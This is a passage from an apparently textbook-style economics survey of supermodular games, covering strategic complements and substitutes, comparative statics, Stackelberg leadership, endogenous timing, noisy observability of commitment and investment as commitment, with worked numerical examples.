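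For example, two shops on a street each decide how many evenings a week to open late, from none to five. The first late evening costs a shop $100, the second $200, and so on up to $500 for the fifth. Each late evening brings in $150 if the other shop opens late at most twice a week, and $450 if it opens late three or more times, because the street then draws a crowd. A shop's best reply is one evening in the first case and four in the second, so the game has two equilibria. In the lowest, both shops open late once a week and earn $50 each. In the highest, both open late four times and earn $800 each.

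### Bounds on reasoning and learning

An action is strictly dominated if another action earns more whatever the other players do. Opening late on five evenings always earns a shop less than opening late on four, and never opening late always earns less than doing so once. Once those two choices are removed, no other choice is dominated. For example, a shop that believes the chance of a crowd is one in three expects $250 an evening and opens late twice.

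Milgrom and Roberts proved that in any supermodular game, the lowest and highest actions that survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions are the ones played in the lowest and highest equilibria. Their proof starts with every player at the highest available action. No player has reason to go above their highest best reply to that profile, so we can remove all higher actions. Repeating this step from each new maximum lowers it until it settles at the highest equilibrium. Starting from the lowest actions raises the minimum to the lowest equilibrium in the same way. Equilibria in which players randomise also lie between these two, as do correlated equilibria, in which players follow signals from a common source.

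If the lowest and highest equilibria coincide, elimination leaves a single outcome. In the price game, if neither firm may charge less than 0 or more than 20, best replies lie between 10 and 18. Best replies to prices in that range lie between 14 and 17.20, then between 15.60 and 16.88, and the interval keeps shrinking towards 16.67. Milgrom and Roberts showed that price competition has only one pure equilibrium under several common forms of demand, including linear demand, so elimination leaves a single outcome in those cases too.

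The same bounds apply to learning. Milgrom and Roberts studied adaptive players, who eventually stop choosing actions that are justified only by play in the distant past. These include players who reply to the last round and players who update beliefs by Bayes' rule. In a supermodular game, their play eventually falls between the lowest and highest equilibria, or gets arbitrarily close to that range. If there is only one equilibrium, play converges to it from any starting point.

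With several equilibria, play may never settle. Suppose each of two shops replies to what the other did last week, and the first starts with two late evenings and the second with three. The next week the first opens late four times and the second once. They then swap these numbers every week, staying within the bounds but never reaching an equilibrium.

### When everyone agrees on the best equilibrium

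If a higher action never harms the others, every player weakly prefers a higher equilibrium to a lower one. In the higher equilibrium, a player could switch to its action from the lower one and do at least as well as it did there, because the others are doing at least as much. Its payoff without switching is at least as high, because it is already best-replying. If higher actions harm the others, as in the arms game, everyone prefers the lowest equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts's examples also include bank runs, in which each withdrawal makes withdrawing more worthwhile for other depositors.

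If higher actions help some players and harm others, the two groups have opposite preferences over the equilibria. Quantity competition between two firms is an example, once one firm's output scale is reversed. If there are several equilibria, each firm does best in the one where it produces most and its rival produces least, which is the worst one for the rival.

When equilibria are ranked, a committed deviation can be profitable by moving play to a better one. Suppose both shops open late one evening a week. If shop 1 switches to two evenings, shop 2 stays at one, and shop 1 earns nothing instead of $50. If shop 1 commits to three evenings, shop 2's best reply is four, and shop 1 earns $750. Shop 1's best reply is then also four, so it can drop its commitment and move to four, and the shops will stay in that better equilibrium. The rule for small steps misses this gain because shop 2 does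 not respond to a small change from one evening.

### How equilibria move after a shock

Monotone comparative statics are results that give the direction in which optimal or equilibrium actions move when a parameter changes. Suppose that raising a parameter in a supermodular game never lowers any player's gain from switching to a higher action. Best replies then rise or stay the same, so the collection of profiles in Tarski's argument loses no members, and the highest equilibrium cannot fall. The lowest equilibrium cannot fall either.

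If the town pays each shop $100 per late evening, the lowest equilibrium rises from one evening to two and the highest from four to five. At $200, the low equilibrium disappears. A shop now opens three evenings even on a quiet street, which brings in the crowd and makes five evenings worthwhile for both. If the town later stops paying, each shop cuts back from five evenings to four and stays there, even if it opened only one evening before the subsidy.

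With straight-line best replies, the size of the change is easy to find. Let

x1 = a + b·x2 and x2 = a + b·x1

where b is the slope of each best reply. In equilibrium, both actions equal a/(1 − b). If a shock raises a by one unit for both players, each action rises by 1/(1 − b). That is 1.67 at b = 0.4, the slope in the price game, and 0.67 at b = −0.5, the slope in the quantity game. The multiplier is the sum of successive replies, 1 + b + b² + b³ and so on. At b = 0.4, the running total goes 1, 1.40, 1.56, 1.62. At b = −0.5, it goes 1, 0.50, 0.75, 0.63, because each reply partly reverses the one before.

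For example, if both firms' unit costs rise by $1 in the price game, each firm's best reply to any given rival price rises by $0.50, and the equilibrium price rises by $0.83.

| Shock of one unit | Slope +0.4 | Slope −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| To both players: change in each action | +1.67 | +0.67 |
| To player 1 only: change in player 1's action | +1.19 | +1.33 |
| To player 1 only: change in player 2's action | +0.48 | −0.67 |

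If b is greater than 1, the multiplier is negative, so both actions fall even though both players want to do more. But the equilibrium is unstable, because each round of replies moves play further from it. Vives and Vravosinos cite Echenique's general version of this point, that in games of complements, equilibria that shift continuously in the wrong direction are unstable.

With substitutes, a shock that raises both players' best replies may still lower one player's equilibrium action. *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2010) explains that the shock gives a player a direct reason to do more, but also an indirect reason to do less, because it leads the others to do more. If the direct effect is at least as strong as the indirect effect for every player, there is a new equilibrium in which nobody does less than before. The test is to compute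 each player's best reply to the old equilibrium after the shock, and then the best replies to those replies. If none of the second replies is below its old equilibrium level, such an equilibrium exists.

Roy and Sabarwal apply this to two firms that compete in quantities and share a subsidy. With linear demand, both firms expand only if firm 1's share is between one-third and two-thirds. If each extra unit of output lowers the price by $1 and firm 1 gets 80 per cent of the subsidy, each extra dollar of subsidy raises firm 1's output by 0.47 and lowers firm 2's by 0.13. Each firm's best response has a slope of −0.5, so its share must be at least half the other's to offset the other's expansion.

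Without such a condition, less is certain. Roy and Sabarwal (2007), in *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set*, generalise a 1997 result by Villas-Boas. They show that after an upward shock, there is no new equilibrium in which at least one player does less than in an old equilibrium and none does more. Some players may still do less if others do more. Neary calls the literature on substitutes less developed, and names Roy and Sabarwal's 2010 paper and a 2021 monograph by Sabarwal among the exceptions.

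### Games of substitutes without a pure equilibrium

Tarski's theorem has no counterpart for decreasing functions. For example, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals 1 up to one-half and 0 beyond it has no fixed point, because it jumps over the line where its value would equal its input. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* notes that games of substitutes without equilibria are easy to construct.

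A game of substitutes with only three players can have no equilibrium in which players choose their actions without randomising. In one example, the players sit in a circle and each chooses Low or High. Low gives a payoff of 0. High gives 1.5, minus 2 if the player on the left also chooses High, and minus 1 if the player on the right does. The actions are strategic substitutes because High becomes less attractive when others choose it. The left-hand player's choice has the larger effect, so each player's best reply is always the opposite of what the player on their left chooses. Player 1 sits on player 2's left, and player 2 on player 3's left. If player 1 chooses High, player 2 chooses Low and player 3 chooses High, so player 1 wants to switch to Low. If player 1 starts with Low, the same reasoning leads player 1 to switch to High. In the only equilibrium, each player randomises, choosing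 High with probability one half.

Four players in a circle could alternate between High and Low, but five, or any other odd number, could not. Neary's theorem of October 2026 covers two-action games of substitutes on a network, where players are affected only by their neighbours. Neary proves that all such games on a given network have a pure equilibrium if and only if the network contains no circle of odd length. Networks without odd circles are called bipartite, which means that the players divide into two groups with links only between the groups.

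On a bipartite network, swapping the names of the two actions for everyone in one group turns the game into one of complements, which has a pure equilibrium. Restoring the names gives an equilibrium of the original game. For any network with a circle of an odd number of players, Neary builds a game with no pure equilibrium, in which each player on the circle wants to do the opposite of the player before and everyone else always prefers the low action.

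The theorem still allows some games of substitutes on an odd circle to have a pure equilibrium. If each neighbour's choice of High lowered a player's payoff by 1 in the three-player game, two players choosing High and one choosing Low would be an equilibrium. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, study two-action games in which each player gives all neighbours equal weight, though players may differ in how many High neighbours change their choice. In these games, a pure equilibrium exists on any network if every player either wants to go against its neighbours or has a dominant action. Neary's counterexamples depend on players who respond more strongly to some neighbours than to others.

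Quantity competition in a single market also avoids the problem. Three competing firms form an odd circle, but each firm's profit depends on its rivals only through their total output. Vives and Vravosinos report that, under standard continuity conditions, such games have an equilibrium if each firm's best reply falls as its rivals' total output rises. There is only one equilibrium if each best reply falls by less than one unit for each unit added to that total. Novshek published an existence result of this kind in 1985, although *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* questions whether the original text contains a real proof.

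### Unordered equilibria and learning that never settles

Roy and Sabarwal (2007) show that no two equilibria of a game of substitutes can be ordered. If every player did at least as much in equilibrium A as in equilibrium B, and someone did more, no player's best reply could be higher in A than in B. But each player's best reply is its own equilibrium action, so nobody could be doing more in A. A game of substitutes with several equilibria therefore has no lowest or highest one to serve as a bound. Such a game also has at most one symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone does the same.

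Suppose two neighbours share a driveway. A snow blower costs $200 and is worth $300 to each of them if either buys one. In each of the two pure equilibria, one neighbour buys and gains $100, while the other pays nothing and gains $300. Each prefers the equilibrium in which the other buys, so unlike the shops, they have no equilibrium that both prefer.

Players in a game of substitutes may not reach an equilibrium even when it is unique. In the quantity game with three firms, each firm produces 1/4 in the only equilibrium, and its best reply is half of 1 minus its rivals' total output. Eliminating dominated outputs removes everything above 1/2 and then stops, because the two rivals can still produce any total from 0 to 1, and every output from 0 to 1/2 is a best reply to one of those totals. If all three firms start at 0.20 and repeatedly reply to last period's outputs, they alternate between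 0.30 and 0.20 forever. With four firms, the swings grow. With two firms, both elimination and repeated replies lead to the equilibrium of 1/3.

*Characterizing Stability Properties in Games with Strategic Substitutes* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2012) shows that a single best-response process is enough to test stability, and so whether learning will succeed. In the three-firm game, if all firms start at zero, their outputs alternate between 0 and 1/2 and do not converge.

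### Deviations with many players

Once one player commits to a deviation, the others play a game among themselves in which that player's action is a parameter. With complements, this remaining game is also supermodular, so its lowest and highest equilibria rise or stay the same when the deviator raises its action. Vives and Vravosinos also report that repeated best replies to such an increase, starting from the old equilibrium, lead to a new one at least as high. The sign rule therefore holds with any number of players, provided that the others respond at all.

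Later rounds of responses increase the effect. Suppose each of three firms raises its price by $0.20 for every dollar either rival adds. If firm 1 commits to charging a dollar more, its rivals first add $0.20 each. They then respond to each other's increases, and each ends up adding $0.25 in total.

With substitutes, later replies can undo earlier ones. Berman and Heller rule this out by assuming "consistent secondary adaptation". When one player deviates and sticks to its new action, each other player replies once, then replies again, taking account of the others' first replies. The assumption requires each replying player's two replies to lie on the same side of its original action.

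Their counterexample has three firms selling complementary goods. Firm 1 sells 120 − x1 − x2 − εx3 units at price x1, where ε is a small positive number. Demand for the other two goods follows the same pattern, with firm 2 affected mainly by firm 3's price and firm 3 mainly by firm 1's. Prices are strategic substitutes and every externality is negative, so by the two-player rule a firm should commit to a higher price. The following table shows what happens when ε is 0.1 and firm 1 instead cuts its price by 2.

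| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 3's price | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 38.71 | 38.71 | 38.71 | 1,498.4 |
| Firm 1 cuts, rivals stay put | 36.71 | 38.71 | 38.71 | 1,494.4 |
| After the rivals' first replies | 36.71 | 38.81 | 39.71 | 1,487.1 |
| After all replies | 36.71 | 38.30 | 39.73 | 1,505.8 |

Both rivals initially raise their prices, which hurts firm 1. But firm 3 raises its price much more than firm 2 does, and firm 2 is highly sensitive to firm 3's price, so firm 2 ends up charging less than in equilibrium. Firm 2's price affects firm 1 most, so the price cut is profitable. The profitable direction reverses only if ε is below about 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, firm 2 still ends up cutting its price, but firm 1 gains less from this than it loses from firm 3's increase.

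This reversal depends on the link between the deviator's two rivals. On a bipartite network, a player's neighbours all belong to the opposite group and have no links to one another. Neary notes that reversing the order of one group's actions turns substitutes into complements, even when players have more than two ordered actions. In the reordered game, when one player raises its action, the others raise theirs or leave them unchanged. In the original order, the deviator's neighbours therefore respond to a higher action by lowering theirs or leaving them unchanged, while members of its own group raise theirs or leave them unchanged. Only its neighbours affect its payoff, so the two-player sign rule still gives the right direction.

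## Is it better to move first or second, and must the move be seen?

A leader acts first, and a follower sees the leader's action and then plays a best reply. Leading is the simplest form of committed deviation, because the leader has already acted when the follower responds. If the follower has only one best reply to each action, a leader never earns less than in simultaneous play, because it can choose its Nash action and the follower will then choose its Nash action too. A player may earn more by following than by leading, or less by following than by moving simultaneously.

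The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied leadership among quantity-setting firms in 1934, and economists still call leader-follower games Stackelberg games.

### The two running examples with a leader

In the quantity game, if the leader produces x1, the follower produces (1 − x1)/2 and the price is also (1 − x1)/2. The leader earns x1(1 − x1)/2, which is highest at x1 = 1/2. The follower then produces 1/4, and the price is 1/4. The leader earns 1/8 and the follower 1/16, compared with 1/9 each in simultaneous play. Total output rises from 2/3 to 3/4, so buyers gain while the firms' combined profit falls.

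In the price game, the follower responds to the leader's price x1 by charging 10 + 0.4x1. The leader then sells 28 − 0.68x1 units and earns x1(28 − 0.68x1), which is highest at a price of $20.59. The follower charges $18.24. The leader earns $288.2 and the follower $332.5, both more than the $277.8 each earns when they move simultaneously. The follower earns more than the leader because it undercuts the leader by $2.35 and sells 18.2 units to the leader's 14.

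The public-good and arms games follow the same two patterns. A neighbour who moves first gives 0.2 to the park instead of 1/3, and the other gives 0.4. A country that moves first holds 0.6 units of arms instead of 1, and its enemy holds 0.8.

| Game | Slope of best replies | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Payoff in simultaneous play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Down | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.111 |
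| Public good | Down | 0.400 | 0.340 | 0.389 |
| Price | Up | 288.2 | 332.5 | 277.8 |
| Arms | Up | −0.90 | −0.64 | −1 |

A player has a first-mover advantage if it earns more as leader than as follower, and a second-mover advantage if the reverse is true. Gal-Or (1985) showed that two identical players have a first-mover advantage when their best replies slope downward and a second-mover advantage when they slope upward.

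### Why a follower never lands in between

In all four games, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than in simultaneous play. Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that this holds for any symmetric duopoly game with a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium, provided that the payoff of a player who best-replies always rises, or always falls, as the other's action increases.

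In the price game, the follower earns more than the leader because a firm that best-replies earns more when its rival charges more. The leader charges 20.59 and the follower charges 18.24. The leader's best reply to 18.24 is 17.29, which would earn it 299.1, so it earns less than that at 20.59. The follower is best-replying to 20.59, which is higher than 18.24, so it earns more than 299.1. If the leader's move hurts its rival, as in the quantity game, the follower earns less than in simultaneous play. The only other possibility is that the leader stays at the Nash action, as in the contest between equals, and then the payoffs from leading, following and simultaneous play are equal.

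Even when firms differ, each has a first-mover advantage under strategic substitutes, provided that both externalities have the same sign. Each firm gains by leading and loses when the other leads, whatever their costs.

With strategic complements, a firm may prefer either to lead or to follow. Suppose firm 2 in the price game has a unit cost of 35, while firm 1 still has none. In simultaneous play, firm 1 charges 25 and earns 625, and firm 2 charges 37.50 and earns 6.25. If firm 1 leads, it charges 30.88 and earns 648.5. If firm 2 leads, it raises its price by only 0.59, because its margin is so thin that extra customers are worth little to it, and firm 1 earns 636.8. Firm 1 therefore prefers to lead, and firm 2 prefers to follow, since it earns 23.6 as follower and 6.5 as leader. Amir and Stepanova (2006), in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*, found more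 generally that a sufficiently large cost advantage gives a firm a first-mover advantage under price competition.

At least one of the two price-setting firms must still prefer to follow. By the argument above, a firm prefers to lead only if its rival would charge more as follower than as leader. If both firms preferred to lead, each firm's leader price would therefore be below its best reply to the other's leader price. The proof of Tarski's theorem shows that any such pair of prices lies at or below the highest equilibrium. But leaders in this game charge more than in equilibrium, so both firms cannot prefer to lead.

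### Who leads when players choose their timing

Von Stackelberg thought that theory could not generally settle which firm would become the leader. Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) let the players decide. Before the game, each player announces whether it will act early or late and must keep to that choice. If they choose the same time, they play the simultaneous game. Otherwise the early player leads. The table gives a firm's profit from each choice.

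| The firm's choice | Quantity game, rival early | Quantity game, rival late | Price game, rival early | Price game, rival late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.111 | 0.125 | 277.8 | 288.2 |
| Late | 0.0625 | 0.111 | 332.5 | 277.8 |

In the quantity game, moving early is better whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore move early, neither leads, and each earns 1/9. In the price game, each firm wants to move at a different time from its rival, so there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one with each firm as leader. Both firms prefer either of these to simultaneous play, but each would rather be the follower. In a third equilibrium, each firm moves early with a probability of 16 per cent. They then move at the same time in 73 per cent of cases, and most of the possible gain is lost.

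When players choose whether to move early or late, moving early against a late rival is always worthwhile, because a leader does at least as well as in simultaneous play. Against an early rival, a player waits only if it does better as a follower than in simultaneous play. If both players do better as followers, there are two outcomes, one with each player leading. If neither does, both move early. If only one does, that player follows.

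Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann classified the outcomes by the signs of the externalities and of the best-reply slopes. When the two externalities have the same sign, complements produce the two leader-follower outcomes and substitutes produce simultaneous play. When the externalities have opposite signs, the reverse holds. If one player's best reply slopes up and the other's slopes down, a single leader emerges, who is the player with the downward slope if the externalities have the same sign and the player with the upward slope if the signs are opposite.

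The earlier example in which firm 1 sets a price and firm 2 sets a quantity belongs to the last of these cases. Firm 2's best reply slopes up, so it should lead. As leader, it cuts its quantity from 20.77 to 15.88, and its profit rises from 431.4 to 476.5. Firm 1 raises its price in response, and its profit rises from 260.9 to 376.8. If firm 1 led instead, it would earn only 288.2, and firm 2's profit would fall to 332.5. These last two profits are the same as in the price game with firm 1 as leader, because once firm 1 has fixed its price, firm 2 picks the same point on its demand curve whether it sets a price or a quantity.

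Amir (1995) showed by counterexample that Hamilton and Slutsky's results also require each player's payoff to always rise or always fall with the other's action. Without this condition, a small move by the leader might help the follower while a larger move in the same direction would hurt the follower. The signs at the Nash equilibrium would then not be enough to determine whether a player should wait.

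### Committing without knowing whether the rival will wait

Players who announce their timing in advance do not risk both trying to lead. Hamilton and Slutsky also studied a second timing game, in which each firm either commits to a quantity in the first period or waits. A firm that commits does not know whether its rival is committing too, while one that waits sees any first-period commitment before it chooses.

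In this game, a leader can emerge even with strategic substitutes. If firm 2 waits, firm 1 does best to commit to 1/2, and firm 2 then does best to wait and produce 1/4. The same holds with the roles reversed. Both firms could also commit to 1/3, but each would do just as well by waiting, and better if its rival produced any other quantity. If both commit to 1/2, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

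Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, asked which of two firms would lead if their costs differed. They used risk dominance, Harsanyi and Selten's criterion for choosing between two equilibria when players are unsure which one the others expect. When each player has two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger.

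Suppose firm 1 in the quantity game has a unit cost of 0.1 and firm 2 has none. Compared with simultaneous play, leading adds 0.017 to firm 2's profit but only 0.009 to firm 1's. If both commit to their leader quantities, firm 2 earns 0.028 and firm 1 loses 0.02. When each firm can only commit to its leader quantity or wait, risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which firm 2 leads, because the product of what each firm would lose by deviating alone is 0.00085 there and 0.00056 in the equilibrium in which firm 1 leads. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that the low-cost firm also leads when the firms can commit to any quantity, but their proof required Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure for tracing how beliefs adjust.

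Uncertain demand gives firms a separate reason to wait. In a model by Sadanand and Sadanand (1996), which van Damme and Hurkens summarise, firms learn what demand is before the second period. Two identical firms both produce late when the uncertainty is large. If one large firm faces many small ones, the large firm commits early and the small ones wait, because none produces enough to influence the others.

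### Why the underdog leads in a contest

In the earlier contest with unit costs of 1 and 2, the favourite's best reply slopes up and the underdog's slopes down. Both externalities are negative, so the underdog leads under Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann's classification.

If the favourite moves first with effort x1, the underdog's best reply is √(x1/2) − x1. The favourite's expected payoff is then √(2x1) − x1, which is highest at x1 = 1/2. This is more than twice its Nash effort of 0.222, and just enough to make the underdog exert no effort. With a smaller cost disadvantage, the underdog would stay in the contest but exert less effort than in the Nash equilibrium.

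If the underdog leads with effort x2, the favourite replies with √x2 − x2. The underdog's expected payoff is then √x2 − 2x2, which is highest at x2 = 1/16, or 0.0625. The favourite also cuts its effort, to 0.1875.

| Order of moves | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Favourite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Favourite leads | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
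| Underdog leads | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.125 |

The underdog wants to move early whatever the favourite does, and it gets nothing if it waits while the favourite moves early. The favourite expects the underdog to move early, so it prefers to wait. Both do better this way than if they moved simultaneously or the favourite moved first. Compared with simultaneous moves, the underdog's chance of winning falls from one in three to one in four, but it saves more in effort than it loses in expected prize.

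Dixit found that a favourite who moves first overcommits, which suggested that leadership could make contests more wasteful. Baik and Shogren (1992), in a comment on Dixit's work, and Leininger (1993), independently, let the players choose when to move and found that the favourite never leads. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) summarises Leininger's result that the players also spend less in total than when they move simultaneously. In the example, the total cost of effort falls from 0.444 to 0.3125, whereas it would have risen to 0.5 if the favourite had led.

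This conclusion depends on a prize of fixed value. *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) studies contests in which effort shrinks the prize, for instance because people who fight over a harvest have less time to grow it. Each player's effort then reduces what either can win, which changes the slopes of their best replies. In such contests, the players may move simultaneously, or the favourite may lead.

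If the only downside of fighting is a smaller prize, both best replies slope the same way at the Nash equilibrium. They slope up if one player's effort reduces the damage that extra effort by the other does to the prize, and down if it increases that damage. Neither case has a unique leader. Either there are two leader-follower equilibria or the players move at the same time.

Suppose two equal groups each have one unit of labour to divide between farming and fighting. The harvest is the square root of the product of their farm labour, and each group's chance of taking the harvest equals its share of the fighting. In simultaneous play, each spends half its labour on fighting and expects 0.25. If one group leads, it cuts its fighting to 0.39 and the other cuts to 0.47. The leader then expects 0.256 and the follower 0.311. In the fixed-prize contest between equals, a leader would stay at the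 Nash effort.

### Leaders who can commit only in part

A firm may be able to rule out some actions without committing to one in particular. Suppose the leader in the quantity game has only two possible commitments, to produce less than 0.40 or to produce at least 0.40. If it commits to at least 0.40, it will produce exactly 0.40, because it would like to produce less but cannot. The follower replies with 0.30, as before, and the leader earns 0.12.

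Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, studied all arrangements in which a leader first commits to a set of actions and both players then choose at the same time. If the available sets are intervals that do not overlap, the leader earns at least its lowest payoff from simultaneous play and at most its payoff from full commitment. With other sets, it can earn less than it would with no power to commit.

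In their example, each firm's best reply to an output of y is (1 − y)/1.2, so the slope is steeper than in the running quantity game. In simultaneous play each firm produces 5/11 and the leader earns 0.124. Now the leader must choose between a middle range, from just above 1/8 up to 1/3, and everything outside that range. If it chooses the outside range, in one possible equilibrium it produces 1/8 and the follower produces 0.73. The leader's best reply to 0.73 would be 0.23, but that lies in the range it gave up, so it produces 1/8, the closest output still available, and earns only 0.024. If it expects this outcome, it chooses the middle range, produces 1/3 and earns 0.081.

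The same mathematics applies when the leader chooses a single action and the follower learns only which set contains it. A follower who learns only whether the leader has produced at least 0.40 will still produce 0.30 if the answer is yes. Accurate but coarse information can therefore preserve part of the leader's advantage.

### Bagwell's objection

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first-mover advantage disappears when the follower's information about the first move is precise but occasionally wrong, even if the noise is slight. The result concerns pure strategies, in which no player randomises.

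*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs in Bagwell's example. Each player chooses S or C, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns one more from C than from S whatever the follower does, and the follower wants to match the leader. So if they move simultaneously, both choose C and each earns 4. If the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, the leader chooses S, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 5.

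Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's action that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it will treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader could then switch to C without affecting the follower's choice and earn 6, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to play S. The only equilibrium in pure strategies has the same outcome as the simultaneous game, with the leader playing C and the follower playing C after either signal.

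The argument holds for an error of any size, as long as every action can produce every signal. No signal can then prove the follower wrong about the leader's action, so a follower who is already sure of that action learns nothing from the signal.

The same reasoning applies when best replies slope up. In the price game, a follower who expects the leader to charge 20.59 charges 18.24 whatever signal it sees. The leader would then do better by charging 17.29. The leader has no reason to change its price only at the Nash price of 16.67, so both firms earn the Nash profit of 277.8. The follower loses more from the noise than the leader does.

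### The reply with mixed strategies

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. They proved that the noisy game always has such an equilibrium close to the leader-follower outcome when the noise is small.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) gives formulas for the mixed equilibria of a similar game, and these also apply to Bagwell's payoffs. If the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower always plays S after a signal of S, and plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a signal of C.

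With an error rate of 1 per cent, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. When the signal is C, the leader is equally likely to have played S or C, since each case has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01. The follower is therefore indifferent between the two moves and plays S 49 per cent of the time after that signal. This keeps the leader indifferent too, because switching from S to C gains one unit directly but lowers the chance that the follower plays S by one half, which loses the leader one unit. The leader earns 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

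In a second mixed equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1 per cent of the time and earns 4.01. The leader therefore keeps nearly all of its advantage in one equilibrium of the noisy game and loses nearly all of it in the other two, so the value of commitment depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the equilibrium that favours the leader. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), however, found in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* that many processes of learning and evolution often led to the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage. Huck and Müller's laboratory subjects moved towards the outcome that favours the leader.

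*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves a weaker guarantee for games with more players. Except for special combinations of payoffs, a game with slightly noisy observation has an equilibrium outcome close to one that could occur if observation were perfect and the followers replied sensibly.

### When a signal can prove the follower wrong

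Choosing between the equilibria is easier if the signal's error is limited. Suppose the follower's signal in the quantity game is always within 0.01 of the leader's output. A follower who sees 0.50 then knows that the leader produced between 0.49 and 0.51, whatever it had expected, so its best reply lies between 0.245 and 0.255.

Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, extended Bagwell's analysis to a continuous range of quantities. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, explain that even with limited errors, Maggi's result holds and the leader produces its Nash quantity in any equilibrium without randomising. To keep the leader there, the follower must plan to produce more than about 0.25 after a signal near 0.50, although this would not be a best reply to any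 output that could have caused the signal. If the follower produced only about 0.25, the leader would produce 0.50 and earn about 0.125 instead of 0.111.

Sequential equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium, excludes such plans by requiring players to respond well even to events they did not expect. Greinecker and colleagues defined it for a class of games with a continuous range of actions and proved that such an equilibrium exists. They also showed that in every sequential equilibrium of the noisy quantity game, the leader's expected profit is close to the full leader's profit if the possible errors are small enough. The players must randomise, but the first-mover advantage returns without a theory of which equilibrium they will select. In Bagwell's example, the same requirement excludes nothing, because any signal there could be an error.

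### When looking has a cost

A follower might also be able to see the leader's action perfectly, but only at a small cost. If it is sure what the leader will do, it has no reason to pay to look, so the leader chooses a best reply to the action it expects from the follower. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including quantity competition and price competition with differentiated goods, even a small cost of looking reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the follower could see nothing. The result also applies to the indirect commitments that Bulow and colleagues studied, in which a firm acts in advance to change how it will compete later. Commitment becomes valuable again if players are less than fully rational, for example if they make random errors but make costly ones less often.

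## How do investments, contracts and subsidies serve as commitments?

A firm that cannot fix its output or price in advance can often make an earlier choice that changes what it will later want to do. It may buy a machine, sign a contract with its manager or receive a subsidy from its government. Each shifts the firm's best-reply curve, so that an action that was not its best reply before becomes its best reply.

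Suppose each unit in the quantity game costs 0.5 to make and the price is 1.5 − x1 − x2. The profit per unit is still 1 − x1 − x2, so each firm still produces 1/3 and earns 0.111. Firm 1 can buy a machine that lowers its unit cost by 0.1. This changes its best reply from (1 − x2)/2 to (1.1 − x2)/2, and in the new equilibrium it produces 0.40 and its rival produces 0.30. Without the machine, firm 1 would want to cut its output to 0.35 when its rival produces 0.30, but with the machine its best reply is 0.40.

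If the machine costs 0.04, its savings on 0.40 units exactly cover its price. Firm 1 therefore earns 0.12, the same as when it committed to producing 0.40 units. The machine would not be worth buying if the rival kept producing 1/3.

The purchase works as a commitment only if it is hard to undo. If firm 1 could return the machine for a full refund after its rival had settled on 0.30, it would, and a rival that expected this would ignore the machine.

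### The two-stage formula

Let K be firm 1's earlier choice, such as the size of an investment. Both firms see K and then play the equilibrium actions x1\*(K) and x2\*(K). Firm 1's payoff is

W1(K) = π1(K, x1\*(K), x2\*(K))

and a small increase in K changes it at the rate

W1′(K) = ∂π1/∂K + ∂π1/∂x1 · dx1\*/dK + ∂π1/∂x2 · dx2\*/dK

The middle term is zero because firm 1 best-replies in the second stage. The first term is the direct effect, which includes the cost of the investment. The last is the strategic effect. If K does not enter the rival's payoff, the rival only moves along its own best-reply curve, and the strategic effect becomes

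∂π1/∂x2 · B2′(x1\*) · dx1\*/dK

As before, the product of the first two factors determines which committed deviations pay. The third factor is the investment's effect on firm 1's own action. It equals the shift in firm 1's best reply divided by 1 − B1′B2′. Dividing by this term accounts for the two firms' further adjustments to each other. The machine shifts firm 1's best reply by 0.05, and dividing by 3/4 gives an increase of about 0.067, from 0.333 to 0.40.

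If the rival could not see K, firm 1 would invest until the direct effect was zero. Economists say the firm overinvests if the strategic effect leads it to invest more than this, and underinvests if the strategic effect leads it to invest less.

### Accommodating a rival

In the price game, suppose each unit costs $5 to make. Each firm then charges $20.83 and earns $250.7. Firm 1 is considering two investments. A machine would lower its unit cost by $2. An advertising campaign would bring it two extra customers at any price, without taking any from its rival.

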